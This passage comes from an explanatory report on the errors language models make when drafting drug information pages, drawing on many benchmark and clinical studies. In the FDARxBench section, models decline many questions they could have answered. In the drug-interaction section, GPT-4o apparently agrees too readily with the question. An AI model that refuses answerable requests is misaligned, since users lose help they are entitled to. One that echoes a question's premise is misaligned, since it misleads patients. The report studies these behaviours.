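A check on the weekly total therefore works only if the software knows which indication the sentence is about. Even then it can miss a smaller error. A page that recommended 2.5 mg daily for arthritis would pass, because the total is 17.5 mg a week. Comparing the draft with the record part by part is more reliable and needs no medical judgement once the record is right.

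Checks on drug names have a similar weakness. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a small system that accepts a drug name only if it appears in the scanned text of a prescription. If the scanner misreads a drug name as another plausible word, the wrong name passes. An earlier version, which required an exact match, rejected correct names that the scanner had spelled slightly differently. The system has no list of real medicines to check names against, but a publisher could easily use one.

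A second language model can also check the text, but some designs could miss dosing errors. *Trustworthiness in Medical Product Question Answering by Large Language Models* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024) proposed splitting an answer into claims, sorting the claims by section of the FDA label, and asking Claude 3 Sonnet whether the label supports each one. On 906 pairs of claims and labels, the model recognised 81% of the unsupported claims. It would probably do worse on a changed dosing interval, because half of the pairs matched a claim with the label of a randomly chosen drug, and such mismatches are usually easy to see. The sorting step is a bigger problem for doses. Its categories cover indications, warnings and side effects, and the checker skips claims that fit none of them. A claim about how often to take methotrexate could therefore go unchecked.

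All of this depends on someone having built the record, and software can do much of that work. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) cites an earlier system, FHIR-GPT, in which GPT-4 converted 3,671 short medication texts into structured records and got more than 90% exactly right. *Automatic Posology Structuration* (Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with older software that recognises medical terms and links them to a standard list, using dose instructions from French prescriptions. Only models with extra training on the task matched the older software's accuracy. The older software structured the text more precisely, while the models picked up more nuances of meaning, so the team recommends using a model only when the older software's output is low-confidence. Either tool can draft a record, but a pharmacist should check each one against the label,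 because any error in it would appear on every page that uses it.

### Where wrong doses come from

A model given the whole methotrexate label might combine correct instructions for different diseases into a wrong one. For example, it might apply "twice a week", from a lymphoma regimen, to arthritis. It might also drop "/m²" from the starting dose for juvenile arthritis, which is 10 mg/m². A child with a body surface area of 0.8 m² should start on 8 mg, so a page that says "10 mg" raises the dose by a quarter. Merging the advice on folic acid would also mislead some patients, because the advice depends on the disease. Doctors should give folic acid to patients with arthritis or psoriasis to reduce side effects, but cancer patients should avoid it unless their doctor directs otherwise, because it may weaken the treatment.

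Language models make similar mistakes with release forms. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write medication orders in the summer of 2025. For the antidepressant bupropion, it wrote 150 mg twice a day without specifying a release form. The pharmacists who marked the order assumed it meant the ordinary tablet, which does not come in 150 mg and is taken three or four times a day. The order would have been correct for the sustained-release tablet. For diltiazem, a heart drug, the model again wrote a twice-daily dose that suits an extended-release form, but the ordinary form requires four doses a day.

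Different salts of the same drug can differ in the same way. Metoprolol succinate is an extended-release drug taken once a day, and its US approval includes heart failure. Metoprolol tartrate is usually a twice-daily tablet and is not approved in the US for heart failure. A page headed "Metoprolol" has to list the doses and indications of each salt separately.

A language model may misidentify a drug from its brand name when the brand is little known outside one country. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a system that reviewed British patients' medicines. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina. The system treated it as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one case, as a calcium channel blocker in another and as an opioid in a third. This inconsistency suggests that the model had not reliably learned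 what the brand contains and was guessing each time. The paper proposes automatic lookups in the British National Formulary and in dm+d, the health service's dictionary of medicines. The system also repeatedly overestimated the risks of creams and other topical products by treating them like tablets, although the body absorbs much less from them.

A single wrong verb can present an off-label use as an approved one. Doctors sometimes prescribe methotrexate for Crohn's disease, but this is not among the six indications on the label, so it is false in the United States to write that methotrexate "is indicated for" Crohn's disease. Training text gives a model many chances to confuse off-label and approved uses, since up to a fifth of prescriptions are off-label, according to Lopez-Martinez. A model can make the same mistake with an unapproved age group, dose or form. A publisher can include off-label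 uses if the page marks them as off-label and cites a source other than the label.

Models also fill gaps with plausible values. For 11 patients, the system in the British study applied a threshold that contradicts the one in UK guidelines. Much newer models still do something similar. *RxScribe Bench* (September 2026) tested models on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. GPT-5.6 invented 600 medication details, about one per test run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented 530. Models more often added an invented active ingredient to an otherwise real entry than invented a whole drug. They may have had only vague information about the brand and supplied an ingredient to complete the entry. Reading prescriptions is a different task from writing a drug page, but a publisher who gives a model a template with an empty "active ingredient" box runs the same risk.

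### Forms and orders from memory

Henry and colleagues measured how often such errors occur when a model is given only a drug's name. They asked GPT-4o to list every form and strength available in the United States for each of 290 drugs, and compared the answers with Lexidrug, a professional reference. The paper's abstract reports a fully correct list for 49% of the drugs, but its results table gives 138 of 290, or 47.6%. On average, the model left out 1.23 products per drug and listed 1.14 that do not exist.

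Those averages make a typical answer look worse than it was. About 64% of the drugs had no more than one error, while 39 drugs had five or more. Errors averaged 0.8 for drugs with fewer than five products and 6.1 for those with more than ten. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 65.6%, which seems to subtract the omissions twice. By its own totals, GPT-4o missed 358 of 2,088 real products, and 330 of the 2,057 products it listed did not exist. It therefore found about 83% of the real products, but about 16% of its list was invented, which is still far too much for a reference page.

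In the medication-order test, the team showed GPT-4o five correct examples and then gave it 38 other drug names, one at a time. Two pharmacists judged the results. Only 25 orders (65.8%) were free of both medication errors and poor abbreviations. The abbreviations matter less to a publisher, who should write terms such as "twice a day" in full. Six of the 38 orders had errors in the medication itself, including the wrong release forms, too few daily doses of the blood-pressure drug hydralazine, and eye drops with no stated strength.

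The prompt did not mention an indication or a patient, so the model had to choose both implicitly. A publisher who asks a model for "the dose of diltiazem" also leaves out both. A more specific request might well have produced better orders, but to write one, the publisher would need to know which forms and indications exist, and would have to get that list from the label.

Small tests of other chatbots point to the same weak areas. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of drug questions in Thailand, found that all three did poorly on available dosage forms and on medicines for children, though each category had only four questions. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications* (2025) compared 15 leaflets by the old ChatGPT 3.5 with CareNotes, a professional set of patient instructions. The leaflets covered the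 diabetes drug tirzepatide, the antidepressant citalopram and the blood thinner apixaban. Most of the four pharmacy experts considered the tirzepatide and apixaban leaflets factually correct, but one found wrong dosing frequencies in some versions of both. Tirzepatide is a weekly injection and apixaban a twice-daily tablet, so neither follows the usual once-a-day schedule.

### Correct statements and missing ones

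The experts' more common complaint about those leaflets was that they omitted information, including what to do after a missed dose, interactions with other drugs, and tirzepatide's warning about thyroid cancer. The 33 pharmacy interns who also judged the leaflets rated them higher than the experts did for both correctness and completeness. A publisher who relies on junior reviewers may therefore approve pages that a specialist would send back.

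Larger tests of search chatbots have found the same pattern. In *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot ten common patient questions about each of 50 widely prescribed drugs in April 2023. They compared the 500 answers with the patient information on Drugs.com. The median answer was 100% complete and 100% accurate, but 26% of the answers the team could score contained at least one statement that conflicted wholly or partly with the reference. For one question, the median answer covered only a fifth of the reference facts. The chatbot also cited Drugs.com more than any other site, so the scores may partly measure how well it copied the reference text.

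Some errors came from misinterpreting the question. When asked whether a patient with kidney failure could take the water tablet hydrochlorothiazide, the chatbot described the drug as a treatment for kidney failure. A drug page with this mistake would list kidney failure as an indication instead of a caution.

In the study, seven medication-safety experts judged what could happen if patients followed the advice in 20 of Copilot's answers, which the researchers had picked because they were inaccurate, incomplete or risky. Of the experts' ratings, 22% were for severe harm or death. That percentage doesn't apply to Copilot's answers in general, but it suggests that some of the worst ones could seriously harm or kill a patient.

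Part of the same team later tested chatbots on questions about cancer drugs that patients take at home. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (Sametinger, Maas and colleagues, 2026), they asked Copilot and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash four questions about each of 20 drugs in June 2024, repeating each question three times. Average accuracy was 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini, but median completeness was only 61.1% and 73.8%, respectively. Both did best on how to store the drug and worst on what precautions to take, an open question that doesn't indicate when the list is complete.

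Gemini's built-in double-check would not have helped an editor find false statements. It highlights a passage in green if a Google search finds similar content, and in orange if the search finds conflicting content or nothing relevant. Of the 1,170 highlighted passages the researchers could compare with their reference sheets, four were false, all of them green. All 185 orange passages were true.

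Omissions remain common in 2026 models, at least on a related task. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Doubao-Seed-2.1 in August on 20 questions about bruised lungs. Of the 44 faults doctors found in the 60 answers, 52% were omissions and 25% were inventions. The team had switched off web search and extended reasoning, so the models could probably have done better. The practical remedy for a drug page is a checklist with one line for each required part of the label, so that an omission leaves an empty line.

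### Giving the model the label

Giving a model the drug's label improves its accuracy a great deal, but accuracy also depends on how much text the model is given. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) has more than 17,000 questions, built from 700 FDA labels with the help of FDA assessors. It tests ten models from memory, with the full label, and with only the passages that contain the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of the strongest models, separately for questions that need one section of the label and questions that need two.

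| Material in front of the model | GPT-5.2, one section | GPT-5.2, two sections | Claude Opus, one section | Claude Opus, two sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 45% | 37% | 39% |
| Full label | 54% | 42% | 56% | 43% |
| Relevant passages only | 82% | 81% | 79% | 73% |

On two-section questions, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with the full label than with no text. Caution may be part of the reason, because the benchmark includes questions whose answers are not in the label, and the leading models declined nearly all of those but also many that they could have answered. For a publisher, a refusal is much less harmful than a wrong dose. Flaws in the test may also explain some of the errors, since one language model wrote the questions, another graded the answers, and human reviewers did not accept every question that survived the filtering. But the gain from replacing the full label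 with the right passages is too large to attribute to flawed questions, because both rows use the same ones.

Finding the right passage is a separate difficulty. Of the search methods Xiong and colleagues tried, the best was an old one that matches keywords. For one-section questions, its top result captured 56% of the relevant passages, and its top ten captured 80%. A publisher of drug pages can mostly avoid the search, because FDA labels in the current format have numbered sections in a fixed order. For methotrexate in rheumatoid arthritis, software can fetch section 2.3 for the dose and section 2.1 for general dosing and safety information. Cross-references in those sections lead to the warnings about folic acid and fatal daily use. The model then receives all the information required for this indication and none of the other five doses.

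Editors also need to check the citations that models attach to their answers. The best model scored 0.53 on one-section questions, where 1 means perfect overlap with the passages behind each question. The score is low partly because drug labels repeat information, so a model can cite a different passage that is equally good. But editors should still expect some cited passages to be about something else.

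### A trial of generated prescription instructions

In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on a task close to leaflet writing. In Brazil, 62 doctors, dentists and nurses wrote prescriptions for invented patients in a simulation of the national record system. Software then produced instructions for the patient, and the professionals judged them without knowing which model had written them. The three versions came from ChatGPT-4.0, the small open model Llama 3.1-8B, and the same Llama model with retrieval from the official patient leaflets. Each version received 66 evaluations.

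ChatGPT-4.0 had the highest median score, at 88.4 out of 100. The Llama model scored 66.5 alone and 79.9 with the leaflets, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Error in the instructions | ChatGPT-4.0 | Llama alone | Llama with leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could lead to incorrect use of the medicine | 15 (22.7%) | 19 (28.8%) | 19 (28.8%) as printed, probably 16 (24.2%) |
| Contradictory or vague | 4 (6.1%) | 23 (34.8%) | 11 (16.7%) |
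| Wrong on a non-medical fact | 1 (1.5%) | 10 (15.2%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Unrelated to the prescription, or meaningless | 7 (10.6%) | 9 (13.6%) | 6 (9.1%) |

The top row contains misprints. The paper lists 19 errors for both Llama versions and gives the rate as 22.8%, but 19 of 66 is 28.8%. For the version with leaflets, the published confidence interval and significance test are both consistent with 16 errors.

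By either count, retrieval halved the number of vague instructions but did little to reduce the dangerous ones. A leaflet covers every patient who might take a drug, whereas the instructions had to fit one prescription, so the leaflet may have added detail without determining the right dose. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate reduction in dangerous instructions. Retrieval made the instructions more complete but did not simplify their language.

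The professionals often disagreed with each other. In one scenario, the six scores for the Llama version with leaflets had a standard deviation equal to 86% of their average. A single reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a leaflet is safe. The models are also old, and Llama 3.1-8B is tiny by current standards, so the error rates are a poor guide to what a late-2026 model would produce. The need to distinguish clearer text from safer text is more likely to remain with newer models.

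### Newer models and specialist tools

Research on these risks is still limited. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 272 papers and reports on AI in pharmacy that mentioned a risk to patients. Of these, 196 mentioned inaccuracy, but only 18 of the 272 devoted at least half their length to risk of any kind. The search ended in March 2025, before the current models existed.

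A newer result suggests that strong models make better use of documents. The current version of *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) compares four models on medication advice, with and without retrieval. Two reviewers, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated only GPT-5.6 Luna higher with retrieval than without it on all five measures. They saw answers about just 12 patient profiles, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

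Another option is a tool made for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, which is among the most widely used and has partnerships with medical journals and professional associations. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) summarises two tests of it from this year. In one, three pharmacists scored five chatbots on 30 real drug questions, using a 25-point scale that covers completeness, false information, evidence, appropriateness and relevance. OpenEvidence came first among the chatbots with an average of 17.82, ahead of ChatGPT's 15.72, but answers by pharmacists scored significantly higher than both.

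The other test covered how to start long-acting injections for psychosis and what to do about a missed dose. OpenEvidence answered 95% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40%. The gap is striking, but the test was small. OpenEvidence got only one answer wrong, which implies about 20 questions. Most of the tools' errors concerned missed doses, where the right action often depends on how late the injection is. A publisher could use such a tool to look for errors in a draft, but the dose should still come from the label, which is free and has no error rate of this kind.

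### When professional databases disagree

All these tests treat some reference as correct. That is reasonable for approved doses and indications in one country, because the label defines them, but the databases that professionals use can disagree about drug interactions. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates in three such databases, Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together the databases listed 1,143 interacting pairs of drugs. Only 107 pairs (9.4%) appeared in all three, and 70% appeared in just one.

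The databases also gave the same severity to only 39 of the 107 pairs they had in common. Micromedex rated 65 as major, compared with 24 for Drugs.com and 17 for Lexicomp. For the cholesterol drug atorvastatin with the blood thinner dabigatran, Micromedex rates the interaction major and recommends avoiding the combination, while the other two rate it minor and recommend no action. Agreement among the three was 0.16 for severity and 0.06 for advice on what to do, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

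Some of this disagreement comes from the method of comparison. The databases use different terms, so the researchers had to sort them into shared categories, treating "therapy modification" in one database as equivalent to "avoid" in another. The prescriptions also came from a single hospital, and all of them included a blood thinner. But sorting the terms differently wouldn't explain why most pairs appear in only one database.

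Henry and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 83 lists of three to six drugs and asked whether any two interacted, with Lexicomp as the answer key. Allowing one web search raised the average score from 54.7% to 69.2%, but on the 24 lists where Lexicomp has no interaction, the median score fell from 100% to 40%. The researchers suggest that the model may have been too likely to agree with the question. The search may also have found interactions that another professional database lists and Lexicomp does not, in which case some answers marked wrong would be right according to that database.

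A publisher therefore has to choose a reference for interactions and name it on the page. One database may support the label "major interaction" while another contradicts it, so an editor can check the label only if it names its source, as in "major interaction (Micromedex, May 2026)". The software should take the severity and the advice from the same source, because a model that draws on all three could easily combine Micromedex's "major" with Lexicomp's "no action". Where the references differ as widely as they do on atorvastatin and dabigatran, the page should report the disagreement and tell readers to ask a pharmacist before they change anything.

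## Rewording medical text without changing its meaning

Drug companies write labels for doctors, in long technical sentences, so publishers usually have to shorten and simplify the text, and sometimes translate it. Each of these steps can introduce errors, even when the publisher starts with the right label.

### One label sentence, rewritten twice

The US label for Glucophage, the metformin brand described earlier, restricts the drug's use in people with weak kidneys, identified by a low eGFR (the kidneys' filtration rate). One sentence from the label, reworded slightly for plainness, is "Starting metformin in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45 is not recommended." Suppose a model shortens this sentence and a second model later simplifies the result.

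| Version | Text | Change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Starting metformin in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45 is not recommended. | None |
| First rewrite | Metformin is not recommended in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45. | "Starting" has gone, so the advice now covers people who already take the drug |
| Second rewrite | Patients with reduced kidney function should use metformin with caution. | The range has gone, and "not recommended" has weakened to "with caution" |

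The first rewrite could lead someone who has taken metformin for years to stop when their eGFR drops to 40. Under the label, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. The second rewrite is too permissive because it seems to allow metformin for people with an eGFR below 30, for whom it is contraindicated. An editor who compared the second rewrite only with the first would not know that the original wording included "starting". Each new version should therefore be written from the label, not from the previous version.

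A writer who wants short sentences may easily cut conditions such as "in adults" or "if kidney function is normal", mistaking them for padding. Rewording can just as easily change the strength of an instruction. "Avoid" and "use with caution" both sound like warnings, but only "avoid" means that the patient should not take the drug.

### Words with a fixed meaning

The EU's terms for the frequency of side effects have fixed definitions, so they can't be replaced with synonyms. An "uncommon" side effect occurs in at least 1 in 1,000 patients but fewer than 1 in 100, and a "rare" one in at least 1 in 10,000 but fewer than 1 in 1,000. A model that swaps the two for variety changes the stated risk roughly tenfold. "Not known" means that the available data don't allow an estimate, so replacing it with "rarely" adds an estimate the data don't support.

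Rewording a percentage can also change its meaning. In the trial reported on metformin's label, 53% of patients taking the drug had diarrhoea, compared with 12% of those on placebo. Rewording this as "metformin causes diarrhoea in 53% of patients" wrongly attributes every case to the drug.

Translation can introduce further errors. "Once" is the Spanish word for eleven, so a Spanish speaker could misread a half-translated "once daily" as eleven times a day.

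### Why similarity scores miss these changes

A publisher that checks thousands of pages with software can miss such changes if the software uses the simplest similarity score, a count of shared words. The misleading first rewrite keeps 13 of the 14 words in the label sentence above, so it would score far higher than an accurate plain version such as "Doctors advise against beginning metformin treatment when someone's eGFR is 30 to 45", which keeps only five.

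BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by using a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers. It matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. This gives credit for synonyms, but words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so a rewording that reverses the meaning can still score well.

In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines* (Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026), GPT-4 reworded 20 of the British health service's guides to injectable medicines. The new versions had BERTScores, an automated measure of similarity, of 0.88 to 0.96 against the originals. An earlier study found an average of 0.815 between two professional translations of the same sentences. But when three pharmacists compared the texts, at least one found an omission in 30 of the 153 subsections (20%)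 and a change of meaning in 18 (12%). GPT-4 had changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure), and "mg/mL" to "mg", which turns a concentration into an amount. It had also softened a safety warning and made a possible side effect sound probable.

The pharmacists often disagreed about what had changed. In 16 of the 18 subsections, only one of them reported a change of meaning, and there was no subsection where all three did. Some of these cases were matters of judgement, but "hypertension" is the wrong word, so at least one pharmacist must have missed that error.

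Texts that score well can also be missing instructions. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Mistral NeMo to write instructions for patients leaving hospital, once with a 21-word instruction and once with a 587-word one that described what to include. The two versions' BERTScores against doctors' own instructions were 79% and 87%. Physicians who reviewed 40 cases judged only 40% of the second version's texts safe as written, although the paper takes its higher score as a sign of clinical reliability. Another 55% needed minor changes and 5% were unsafe, compared with 85% unsafe for the first version.

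In one case, the doctor's instructions covered changes to six drugs, and the weaker version mentioned none of them. The stronger version told the patient about a new drug, metoprolol, but omitted the instruction to stop atenolol, which metoprolol was replacing. Both drugs slow the heart, so taking them together could be dangerous.

### From one trial to a general rule

Drug pages often summarise research as well as labels, and models tend to make the findings sound broader than they were. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of these:

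- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

One of the originals was a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. In young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarised it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with placebo and the period, and added a claim of safety that was not in the original conclusion. Another study found that healthy habits were "associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had gestational diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also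 presents an association as a cause. Women with healthier habits may differ in other ways that protect them.

The table shows the share of texts with a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and their summaries by four of the models.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | Not applicable |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
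| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Warning the models against inaccuracies made three of these four worse. In a separate test on full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts wrote for a medical journal's digest.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true, so these figures are not error rates. A patient leaflet also has to use the present tense and recommend actions. But a summary that drops the dose or the patient group is a problem on a drug page even if the broader statement is true.

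*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) found that newer models still overstate their sources. Unlike the earlier study, it tested long research reports drawn from many documents. A judge model scored how far each main conclusion went beyond the evidence in the cited documents. On one set of questions, it found material overstatement in 27% to 29% of conclusions by two GPT-5.6 models, 52% by Claude Opus 5.5, 60% by Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research. The judge may be too strict, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its findings of overstatement.

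The models often wrote from search snippets, and Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited. Instructions to match the strength of the evidence reduced Sonnet 5's share of overstated conclusions from 61% to 44%. Supplying the full documents without those instructions reduced it to 51%, and doing both reduced it to 25%. Unlike the vague warning in the earlier study, these instructions specified what to preserve. A publisher should similarly give the model the complete relevant section of the label and tell it to keep every condition.

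### Google's AI Overviews

The best-known case of lost context comes from the Guardian's January 2026 investigation of health advice in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying.

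The error in the liver-test example was less obvious. The news site Storyboard18 reported that when someone searched for the normal range for liver blood tests, the overview listed numbers without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Readers with abnormal results could have concluded that they were healthy. Each range might have been right for some group of patients, and if so, checking only that the numbers appeared in a source would have missed the error.

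Google then removed the overviews for that search and for a similar one about liver function tests. A spokesperson said Google does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. The Guardian found that slightly reworded searches could still bring up overviews. Android Authority noted that Google had removed them only for specific phrases.

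Blocking a phrase does not correct the underlying answer. A reference page is easier to correct because everyone reads the same text, so one correction is enough for that page. The publisher could state which patients and laboratory each range applies to, or tell readers to use the range printed on their own results.

A newspaper reports the worst examples it finds, so the investigation gives no error rate. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that independent researchers can't measure the harm because no record of it exists outside the platform. In November, British health charities including Liver UK (2026) asked the government to set safety standards for AI-generated health information and to monitor its effects on patients.

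### Tests of generated leaflets

Suleman, Massraf and Licenik (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Draft Safe, Reliable Patient Leaflets*, compared seven generated leaflets about driving after a stroke with the one published by the Stroke Association, a British charity. They made the leaflets in September 2025 from a one-sentence request. In the table, TIA means transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, and DVLA is the UK's driver licensing agency.

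| Leaflet | Overall score | Misinformation (0 is best, 6 worst) | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke Association | 72.8% | 0 | None |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 68.3% | 2 | Named a DVLA form that does not exist |
| Microsoft Copilot | 66.4% | 2 | Left out the rule on multiple TIAs, a DVLA form and the penalties for breaking the rules |
| ChatGPT-5 (Thinking) | 66.3% | 1 | Left out psychosocial support |
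| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 1 | Left out psychosocial support |
| ChatGPT-5o (the paper's name for it) | 51.7% | 0 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.8% | 2 | Overstated how soon to tell the DVLA; left out fines |
| Perplexity | 29.8% | 3 | Left out fines; could discourage people from telling the DVLA in the first month |

The overall score is a poor guide to which leaflet is safest. Suleman and colleagues intended their weights to favour safety, but four readability formulas make up 42% of the total and misinformation only 21%. A leaflet with an invented form therefore came second, while a generated one with no detected errors came sixth. Claude and Perplexity also made opposite mistakes about the rule that ordinary drivers don't generally have to report a stroke in the first four weeks but may have to later if problems persist.

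*Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets* (Hata, Oami and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for leaflets on post-intensive care syndrome, the physical and mental problems that can follow a stay in intensive care. The team started with 72 drafts, removed very short or off-topic ones, and kept the longest from each combination of model and prompt. Two doctors then rejected seven more. Ten people rated the remaining nine, which averaged at least 6.8 out of 10 on every criterion and contained no harmful content. These scores show that people can pick good leaflets from a large batch, but they don't measure the quality of a typical draft.

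The 2024 models wrote their drafts in English, usually from the Japanese version of a clinical guideline. GPT-4o then turned the drafts into Japanese leaflets. The evaluators rated only the final leaflets, so any missing condition could have been lost at either step.

Simplifying an existing document is closer to what a drug publisher does. *The ethics of simplification* describes a test in which a model rewrote 100 radiology reports at a 12- or 13-year-old's reading level. In 20 of them, the changes could have affected the patient's treatment. Eight of those 20 contained an inappropriate generalisation, seven left something out and seven converted something incorrectly, so at least one report had more than one fault.

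### The case for rewording

Leaving official text unchanged is also risky, because a patient may give up before reaching a contraindication. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* notes that leading US health organisations recommend writing patient materials at or below a sixth-grade reading level, about age 11 or 12. Official leaflets can be much harder than that, and very long. *A comparative analysis of clinical quality and readability* compared leaflets from Türkiye and the United States for nerve-pain drugs with the same active ingredients. The Turkish leaflets were more complete but about four times as long, and they scored lower for overall quality.

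Models can make text much easier to read without an obvious loss of accuracy. Cohen, Tailor and colleagues (2026), in *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, asked three chatbots from January 2025 for leaflets on ten uncommon eye conditions. Requesting a seventh-grade level made the text four to seven grades easier, though it still missed the target. Specialists' accuracy ratings fell only slightly, for example from 4.70 to 4.60 out of 5 for ChatGPT. The information they most often found missing from the simpler versions was about long-term monitoring, which is very important for a lasting condition.

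Patients seem to like generated text more than experts do. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives preferred simplifications by the open model Gemma 3 to those by professionals on every measure, but both expert raters found the human versions more complete. Similarly, in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital reviewed 292 pairs of summaries and found the generated ones more concise and about as correct, but less complete. Patients can judge whether a text is clear but usually can't tell what is missing, so text they rate highly still needs an expert check.

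### Locked phrases and controlled vocabulary

The simplest protection is to stop the model from rewriting the riskiest words. The system that wrote artificial German hospital letters used placeholders so that the model never handled names and numbers, and the same method works for medical wording. Software replaces a phrase with a placeholder before the model sees the text, then restores the phrase afterwards. The replaced phrase has to include the condition, because replacing only "30 and 45" in the metformin sentence would not have preserved "starting". The software should also check that every placeholder appears exactly once in the output, because a model can still leave one out or attach it to the wrong sentence.

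Locked phrases from a label may still be too technical for patients. A controlled vocabulary solves this by giving each regulatory term one approved translation into plain language. The EU's standard template for patient leaflets already does this in part. It puts contraindications under "Do not take" and gives a number with each frequency word. A publisher's own list might begin like this:

| Source wording | Approved wording on the page | Wording to reject |
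|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated | Do not take | Not recommended; use with caution |
| Starting is not recommended | Doctors advise against starting | Stop taking; use with caution |
| Use with caution | Talk to your doctor before taking | Do not take; safe to take |
| Common (EU frequency) | Common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people | Often; many people get |
| Was associated with | Was more (or less) common among people who | Causes; prevents |

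A pharmacist needs to approve each entry in a list only once, and the software can then apply it to thousands of pages. Publishers need separate lists for each language and country.

### Comparing sentences and testing readers

An editor needs to compare the rest of the text with the source, taking each source sentence in turn and finding its counterpart on the page. The two should match in who they apply to, under what conditions, what those people should do and how strong the instruction is. The editor starts from the source because someone who reads only the finished page can't see what is missing.

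Having a model reword medical text in short segments may reduce omissions without preventing other mistakes. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, medical experts considered the simplified text complete in 92% of ratings when the model worked segment by segment and in 78% when it simplified the whole document at once. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Ratings for correctness were slightly lower with segments, at 80% against 85%.

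A second model can do a first comparison, but it may accept broad statements too readily. *Generics in science communication* found that language models rated unquantified scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did. Asking narrow questions is probably safer than asking whether two texts agree. For the metformin sentence, the checker could ask whether the page still limits the advice to people starting the drug.

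Any short text has to leave out some detail. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that whether readers can recover the missing context matters more than how much a summary removes. On a drug page, linking each simplified statement to its section of the label would help, but the page still has to include contraindications, because few patients will follow the links.

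A publisher should also test the page on the people who will use it. Readability formulas mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so deleting a qualifying condition can improve the score. In the study of injectable medicines, GPT-4's revisions lowered the required reading level by only about a third of a school year. Two of the service's other guides had already been through rounds of user testing and rewriting, and those versions were easier to read than GPT-4's. Jones and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which user-tested guides led to 2.5 times as many injections without errors.

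A good way to test reworded text is to have readers apply it, rather than say whether they like it. For the metformin page, a tester could ask, "You have taken metformin for two years and your eGFR is now 40. What should you do?" Readers should answer that they would talk to their doctor before changing anything. If several say they would stop taking the drug, the rewording probably dropped the word "starting".

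## Taking institutional statistics from the right source

A drug page for one country can rely on a single authoritative document, the label, but a figure about a country, university or hospital may have many sources. *StatGPT* (Hurree Gobin, 2024), a presentation for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), shows 15 places to look up US growth and inflation. Some are agencies that produce the figures, while others, such as Statista, mostly republish them. Data Stewards, a site about data governance, notes that such copying often leaves users unsure who produced a figure.

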